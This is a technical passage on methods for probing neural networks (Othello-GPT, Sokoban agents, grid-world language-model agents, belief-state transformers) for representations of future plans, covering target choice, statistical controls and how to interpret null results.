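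The method can't really show whether a model has already planned the next paragraph, because it decodes whatever the model would write next. In the middle of the first paragraph, that is the rest of the first paragraph, so a model that had already planned the second would get the same low score as one that hadn't. A probe trained at those earlier tokens to predict the content of the next paragraph would be a fairer test. Pochinkov and colleagues note that sentences or other units may suit these models better than paragraphs.

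### Maps, routes and moves in a grid world

Language models that act as agents allow a direct comparison between coarse and fine targets, because their plans consist of moves. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes probes of GPT-OSS-20B as it navigated to a goal on grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. The researchers compared activations from just before the model began to reason with those from just before it gave its first action.

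One pair of probes predicted what each square contained. On 11 × 11 grids, a probe with a hidden layer was right on 75.7% of squares, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The decoded map was blurred, but even on the largest grids it placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average.

Another probe, a small transformer, predicted the next ten actions at once. It got the first action right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after. Longer sequences were easier to predict before reasoning than after, though even then the probe got all of the first five actions right in only 7.3% of cases. Map accuracy also fell with reasoning, from 75% to 60%. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the activations from a broad picture of the grid towards the next move.

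They compared the 7.3% with random guessing among four directions, which gets all five actions right 0.1% of the time. A fairer baseline would use the goal's approximate location. On an open grid, the agent needs only two directions to reach it, and guessing between them gets all five actions right 3.1% of the time.

The exact sequence may also be too specific a target. If the goal is three squares to the right and two down, ten orders of moves are equally short. A model may have planned to reach the goal without having planned the order. If all ten orders were equally likely, even a perfect reading of its plan would predict the whole sequence only one time in ten. Similarly, a language model may have planned to write that the picnic is postponed without having planned the wording.

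Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, chose a target that doesn't depend on the order. Their agents moved on 5 × 5 grids and could see only neighbouring squares. They labelled each possible move with the distance remaining to the goal after that move, given the obstacles found so far. Linear probes usually ranked the best move first, even when an obstacle made the most direct move a mistake.

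The agents often chose a worse move anyway. Across three models, the probe was right and the agent wrong in 34% to 58% of situations, while the reverse was true in less than 2%. Changing the activations along the probe's direction had small and inconsistent effects on the choice. Luo and colleagues then learned a second direction, based on how the activations change when a square is blocked or free. Using it to push Qwen2.5-7B towards the move the probe indicated raised the model's success rate on 100 test grids from 14% to 30%.

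## Finding a target when the format is unknown

The targets that worked in the earlier experiments matched, at least roughly, the format in which the network stored the information. Researchers rarely know that format in advance. They can choose a target by reasoning from the task, treating some probe failures as clues, examining the network's parts directly, or testing many targets at once. Each method replaces knowledge of the format with an assumption, and fails when that assumption is wrong.

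### Reasoning from the task and the architecture

The rules of a task can suggest a frame and a unit. In Othello, the symmetry between players suggests a frame, and in Sokoban, the local effect of each move suggests a unit. The architecture can suggest where to read, as it does for the Sokoban agent, whose memory is laid out like the board.

In an appendix on applying their method to other agents, Bush and colleagues name two assumptions behind their Sokoban probes, and the first step of the method adds a third:

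- **Localisation.** The agent stores information about a square at that square's position in memory. They expect this to hold for some other agents with convolutional networks, such as those that play Atari games, but not for agents that control simulated robots with ordinary fully connected networks. For those, a probe would have to read all the activations in a layer.
- **Linearity.** The agent represents the concepts linearly. Otherwise, researchers need non-linear probes.
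- **A good guess.** The researcher can think of the concepts that the agent might plan with.

Their example for the third is Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. They suggest that an agent might plan which bricks to remove over the next ten hits of the ball. The rules make the brick a natural unit, and counting hits is more natural than counting time steps, but the rules give no reason to choose ten.

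This approach assumes that training leads a network to the format a person would consider efficient. Two earlier cases are evidence against relying on this assumption. The symmetry between players holds in chess too, yet probes with fixed white and black labels decode the board well in some chess networks. The target that worked in Sokoban did poorly in Mini PacMan, although the agents had the same design.

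The architecture also doesn't determine which layer to probe. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC agent with nine layers and a single update per step. Their probes clearly detected its plans for the boxes only in layers six to eight, and its own path only in layers eight and nine. Probing only the first five layers would have found little evidence of either, even with the right target.

### A theory that supplies the target

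Sometimes researchers can derive the target from a theory of the task before any probing. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves between hidden states and emits a token at each move. An observer who sees only the tokens can't be sure of the current state, but can calculate the probability of each state. These probabilities are the observer's belief state.

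Let η be the belief state, written as a row of probabilities. For each token x, let T(x) be a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. After seeing x, the new belief state is

η′ = η T(x) / (sum of the entries of η T(x))

One of their examples is a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Call its states Z (about to emit 0), O (about to emit 1) and R (about to emit a random digit). Applying the formula gives these beliefs:

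| Digits seen so far | Z | O | R | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 50% | 50% |
| 1, then 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 0, then 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

All three rows have the same prediction for the next digit but different predictions for the digit after it. A network that kept only its next prediction would lose information it needs one step later. Shai and colleagues therefore expected transformers to keep the whole belief state, even though training rewards only next-token prediction. This gave them an exact target, the probability of each hidden state.

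The main test used Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens. Its possible belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. A linear regression from the 64 activations of the final layer to the three probabilities in the belief state reproduced this pattern, including on the 80% of the data held out from fitting. When the labels were shuffled among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle, so the pattern did not come from the fitting method.

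The second process emits two random bits and then a third that is the exclusive or of the first two. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. The regression failed on each layer alone and worked only on all the layers together. The distances between the recovered belief states agreed closely with the theory (R² = 0.95) and much less well with differences in next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

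Shai and colleagues explain that the final layer needs only what affects the next token, so a network can drop other distinctions before that layer. A researcher who had exactly the right target but tested one layer at a time would have reported a null result, and the same could happen in other probing studies. The evidence for this second process is somewhat weaker, because reading all the layers together gives the regression more weights to fit and the shuffling control was for Mess3.

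The theory determines which distinctions a good predictor must keep, but not how it represents them. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the exclusive-or process perfectly but doesn't represent the belief states linearly. The linear representation found in trained networks is an experimental result, and a network with a different training history could be an exception.

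Scale is the larger obstacle, because these processes had only three to five hidden states and two or three possible tokens. Nobody can write down the hidden states behind ordinary text, and Shai and colleagues expect that a network could represent them only in compressed form.

Othello shows why compression matters for the choice of target. Shai and colleagues point out that in games like Othello the belief state is the position. If a network had one activation for every possible position, a linear probe could read any fact about the board, including which discs are black, by adding up the activations for the positions where the fact holds. Othello-GPT has only 512 activations per layer for each move, so it has to compress the positions. The theory does not determine whether the compressed version will use "black" or "mine".

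The belief states also describe a process that the network only observes. They are an example of how to choose targets about the future in general, but they are not evidence that a network plans its own actions.

### Using a gap between probes as a clue

When a linear probe fails and a slightly more flexible one succeeds on the same labels, the labels may combine simpler variables that the network stores linearly. Nanda favoured this explanation of the original Othello result from the start, but thought the success of the original interventions was moderate evidence for a truly non-linear representation.

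Splitting the data can distinguish them. The researcher lists factors that might reverse the meaning of a label, such as whose turn it is, then trains a separate linear probe on the examples with each value of the factor. In Othello, Nanda's split into odd and even moves exposed the player-relative frame. In general, the two probes can come out in three ways:

| Result of the split | Likely explanation | What to try next |
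|---|---|---|
| Both accurate, weights nearly opposite | The label is a stored variable times the factor | Reverse the labels for one value of the factor and train one probe on everything |
| Both accurate, weights unrelated | The network stores the information separately in the two cases | Keep two probes, or find out why the cases differ |
| Both inaccurate | Another factor is involved, or the format is not linear | Split by something else |

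Comparing only the probes' weight vectors can mislead, because when many activations rise and fall together, quite different weights can give almost the same predictions. It is safer to apply each probe to the other half of the data and reverse its answers, as Nanda also did.

A factor can have more than two values. Suppose an agent stores its next turn as "left" or "right" relative to the way it faces, but the labels are compass directions. A right turn is then labeled "east" when the agent faces north and "south" when it faces east. If the researcher split the data by the direction the agent faces, the probe's weights for "east" in the north-facing group would match its weights for "south" in the east-facing group. Comparing all the classes across all the groups would reveal the full translation between relative turns and compass directions.

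The method works only if the researcher suspects the right factor, and it takes more probes and more data when there are several. Suppose a label is the product of a stored variable and two unrelated factors, each equal to +1 or −1. If the researcher splits the data by only one factor, the other still reverses half the labels in each group, so the probes trained on both groups fail. The researcher has to split by both factors at once. With ten candidate factors, there are 45 pairs to try, and splitting by any pair leaves each probe with a quarter of the training data.

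A gap between the linear and non-linear probes also appears only when the non-linear probe can do the missing computation. The two-layer Othello probe only had to multiply two quantities. To find an action ten steps ahead from arrows on squares, a probe would have to follow the arrows one after another. A small non-linear probe would probably fail at that too, so there would be no gap even though the network represents the route.

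The opposite error is just as possible, because the flexible probe may be computing the answer itself. In the extreme case, it could work out the whole board from the list of moves. Comparing it with the same probe on an untrained copy of the network helps but doesn't rule this out. Training might make the network's record of past moves easier for the probe to use without the network computing the board, and the probe would then do better on the trained network.

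The design of the probe can even create a gap. In the grid-world experiments in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, a probe with a hidden layer read the map far better than a linear one, which might suggest that the model stores the map non-linearly. But the probe's input was the model's activations followed by the row and column of the square in question. If the linear probe had the same input h, its score for a class k was

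score = w · h + a × row + b × column + a constant

where w, a and b are the weights for class k. The term w · h is the same for every square of a given grid. The activations could therefore raise the score for "wall" or "goal" everywhere at once, but could never indicate where the goal was. Such a probe would fail even if the model stored the whole map linearly. A fair comparison would give the linear probe separate weights for each square.

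### Reading the format off the network

A researcher can also examine the network's parts instead of guessing the format. Jenner and colleagues based the form of their chess probe on an attention head they had found this way. In the most thorough example, Taufeeque and colleagues returned to the Sokoban network from their earlier probing study. Its memory has 96 channels, 32 in each of three layers, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 by hand and sorted them by what each seemed to track.

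| What the channel tracks | Channels |
|---|---|
| Future moves of boxes in one direction | 20 |
| Future moves of the agent in one direction | 10 |
| Future moves in two or more directions | 29 |
| The agent's next action | 8 |
| Positions of goals, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| Nothing they could identify | 21 |

They call the first three groups path channels. If the channel for "box moves right" is strongly active on a square, the network will push a box on that square to the right. To check the classification, they erased what the channels carried over from the previous update and let the network recompute them from the current input. Erasing the 59 path channels this way cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for a random 37 of the path channels. The other channels therefore matter much less for planning, but they still have some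 effect.

These channels make it possible to check how close the earlier probes' targets came to the real format.

| Property | Target in the earlier probes | Format in the channels |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Entering the square (Bush and colleagues' agent target) or leaving it (their box target and both of Taufeeque and colleagues' targets) | Leaving the square |
| Horizon | The next occurrence only | Separate channels for roughly the next 10 steps and for later moves |
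| Position | The square itself | Often shifted by a square or two, by an amount that differs between channels |
| Value | One of five classes | A strength, which can be negative where an obstacle blocks the way |

The targets were correct in the most important respects, since they gave each square one label, included a direction in it and left the exact timing unspecified. Their errors reduced accuracy somewhat, but the plan was still detectable.

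The shift in position is the least obvious difference. Some channels store the number relevant to a square one or two squares away, so a probe that reads only that square reads the wrong position in those channels. This rarely matters on straight stretches of a route, where neighbouring squares have the same arrow, but it does matter at turns. It may partly explain why Bush and colleagues' probes improved when they read a three-by-three patch of squares, although that study used a different network.

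Taufeeque and colleagues also repeated the intervention test from their earlier study, but edited the channels directly instead of using the probe's weights. The best-case success rate rose from 20.7% to 53.2% for the agent's own direction, but only from 82.5% to 86.3% for boxes. They conclude that the probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The weak effect of the earlier agent-direction edits was therefore partly due to the probe's weights, and isn't evidence that the target was wrong. Some of the remaining failures probably occur when the agent is pushing a box, because the agent-direction channels matter only when it isn't.

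This method depends on single channels having meanings that a person can recognise, as most channels did in this network of about 1.3 million parameters. Inspecting a language model by hand is much less practical, because it has thousands of activations at each position in each of dozens of layers. Taufeeque and colleagues also caution that other architectures may learn different algorithms.

This route also depends on the choice of target. Taufeeque and colleagues automatically labelled channels in four more networks of the same design. For each channel, they measured how well its activation separated squares where a given move would happen from squares where it would not. They tested box and agent moves in all four directions, with different shifts in position and both signs of activation, and accepted a label if the AUC (0.5 for chance, 1 for perfect separation) exceeded 0.95. All the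 networks had both short-term and long-term channels. But the method can only find kinds of channel that the researchers had already described. In the network they had labelled by hand, it recovered the box and agent channels with an F1 score of 73.7%.

The same limit applies to the neurons in Othello-GPT. Singh and colleagues' decision trees described fewer than half of the layer-5 neurons well. The others may combine more than four conditions, vary continuously, or respond to something outside the 320 features the researchers picked by hand.

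### Searching a family of targets

When neither the task nor the network's parts suggest a format, a researcher can define a family of targets and test them all. For a grid game, the family might combine:

- two frames: compass directions, or directions relative to the way the agent faces;
- three units: a square, a box or the whole board;
- four horizons: a fixed offset, a window, the next occurrence, or everything up to a chosen event.

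This gives 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 targets. Suppose the network stores none of them, and each test has a 5% chance of a false hit, meaning that the probe beats its baseline only through luck in the sample. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false hit is

1 − 0.95^24 ≈ 0.71

Testing each target at three layers makes 72 tests and raises the chance of at least one false hit to about 98%. Real targets overlap, since a square the agent enters in the next 8 steps is also one it enters in the next 16. This overlap lowers that chance but makes false hits come in groups, which can look like agreement between targets.

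Choosing the best of many targets also inflates its score. If none of the 24 has a real advantage over its baseline, and chance gives each measured advantage a standard deviation of about one percentage point, the largest will average about 1.9 points. On new data, that target's advantage would average zero.

A simple remedy is to confirm the result on data not used in the search. The researcher trains the probes on one set of episodes, selects the best target on a second, and tests that target once on a third. Because there is only one final test, the chance of a false hit is back to 5%. The sets must contain different episodes, ideally from different levels, because neighbouring steps of the same episode are nearly identical.

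The alternative is to require stronger evidence from every test. Dividing the 5% by 24 gives a threshold of about 0.2% per test, which keeps the overall chance of a false hit at or below 5% even when the tests overlap. The stricter threshold also misses more real effects. An effect that a single test would detect 80% of the time would pass it only about 36% of the time. Researchers who want to report an absence should be wary of this method because it makes null results more likely.

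Confirming a result on the third part of the data guards against targets that scored well by luck, but not against targets whose labels can be predicted from the input alone, since those labels will be predictable there too. The search should therefore rank targets by how far the probe's score exceeds the input baseline. Bush and colleagues chose their 16-step window for Mini PacMan through an informal search, so it is only a rough guide.

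Several targets can pass the held-out test because they are correlated with each other. Editing the activations can help identify the one the network uses, as it did with box directions in the first Sokoban study by Taufeeque and colleagues. A failed edit is hard to interpret, however. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that some of their edits failed because they changed only one square, which left the rest of the memory in conflict with the new plan.

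An error in the horizon usually lowers a probe's score gradually, so a few well-spaced windows may be enough to find a trace of a plan. An error in the frame can cancel the signal completely, as it did in Othello. It therefore makes sense to fill more of the family with different frames and hidden factors than with similar horizons. The family above does not include the Sokoban network's real format, which has two horizons and shifted positions, but the search would still have succeeded there because the next-occurrence target is close enough.

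### What a null result can claim

Even if the search fails, the networks of many agents must still contain information about their future actions. If an agent always takes its highest-scoring action, its activations and the remaining layers together determine the next action.

The same holds for later actions when the environment is also predictable. Anyone who had the board, the agent's memory and weights, and the rules of Sokoban could simulate the rest of the episode. A sufficiently powerful probe could learn to do this even if the agent never looked past its next move.

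A network computes its activations from the input it has seen so far, so they can't contain information about the future that the input lacks. The network can, however, convert information that is hard to work out from the input into a form that is easy to read. Measuring how much information the activations contain therefore doesn't remove the need to choose which form to look for. Even the mutual-information method of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, which needs no labels, measures only the information that remains after a particular compression of the activations.

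A defensible null result therefore covers only certain targets and a certain kind of probe. Its shortest version is "no target in this list, with this probe". A full version also gives:

- every target that the researcher tried, including those dropped early;
- the type of probe and the activations it read;
- the number and kind of examples;
- the baseline, and the smallest advantage over it that the test could have detected.

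In Bush and colleagues' test of action sequences, linear probes on the whole memory of one layer, trained on about 107,000 steps, predicted the agent's action one to ten steps ahead only slightly better than linear probes on the board. Their conclusion about how the agent plans goes further than this result.

The last item on the list is the easiest to leave out. Researchers can measure it by planting a signal of known strength in the activations, as Han and colleagues did for the final answer. Without this measurement, nobody can tell whether the network has no plan or the experiment was too small to find one.

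### When a list of failures becomes good evidence

A carefully built list of failures can be strong evidence against planning, depending mainly on how often the search would succeed on a network that does plan. Suppose a researcher thinks a network is equally likely to plan or not, and the search wrongly reports a plan 5% of the time when there is none. If the search finds a plan 90% of the time when there is one, a null result lowers the probability of a plan from 50% to about 10%. If it finds a plan only 30% of the time, the probability falls only to about 42%.

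| Probability of finding a plan that exists | Probability of a plan after a null result |
|---|---|
| 30% | 42% |
| 60% | 30% |
| 90% | 10% |

A search is most likely to have a high success rate across similar networks. Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels in all five networks that they trained with the same design on the same game. If the same search found nothing in a sixth, that network would probably work differently, since the targets and the probe had worked on the other five. The agent's behaviour provides a further check. Bush and colleagues' nine-layer agent solved an extra 5.3% of medium-difficulty levels when it had five steps to think before acting. If a search finds no plan in an agent that benefits from extra thinking time, the list of targets is the first thing to doubt. A null result is more convincing when the agent's behaviour shows no sign of planning either.

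The strongest objection is that researchers could measure the 90% success rate only on networks they know to plan, and they mostly know this because an earlier probe or inspection found the plan. The sample would therefore leave out networks with unfamiliar formats, so the measured rate is probably too high for those networks, which matter most here. Adding targets to the list doesn't solve this, because every new target is one that somebody thought of. The hand-built transformer that solves its task without linear belief states shows that a network can perform well without a format that a linear probe can read.

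Later evidence weakened a null result from the Sokoban work. In their first study, Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the network searches, meaning that it compares several plans before it acts. They trained a probe for the value of each plan, and it failed. The benefit of extra thinking time also did not correlate with the effort that a standard search algorithm needed for the same level. They concluded that the network does not perform this kind of search, but gave the finding "low confidence" and noted that the network might search with a different heuristic.

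When researchers looked directly at the channels in the later study, they found two routes for the same box active at once. Each route's strength on the board worked somewhat like a value. Channels for different directions suppressed one another on the same square, and only the stronger route stayed active. When the researchers removed the connections that caused this suppression, both routes stayed active.

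The strength can be higher for a longer route than for a shorter one, unlike a value in the usual sense. In one test, the researchers started the network with two partly built routes from a box to its goal, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing two squares. The network completed both and chose the longer one, because it arrived with the stronger activation. When the researchers left three squares missing from the longer route, the network chose the shorter one. A probe trained on a more conventional definition of value could therefore have missed a quantity the network used to choose between plans.
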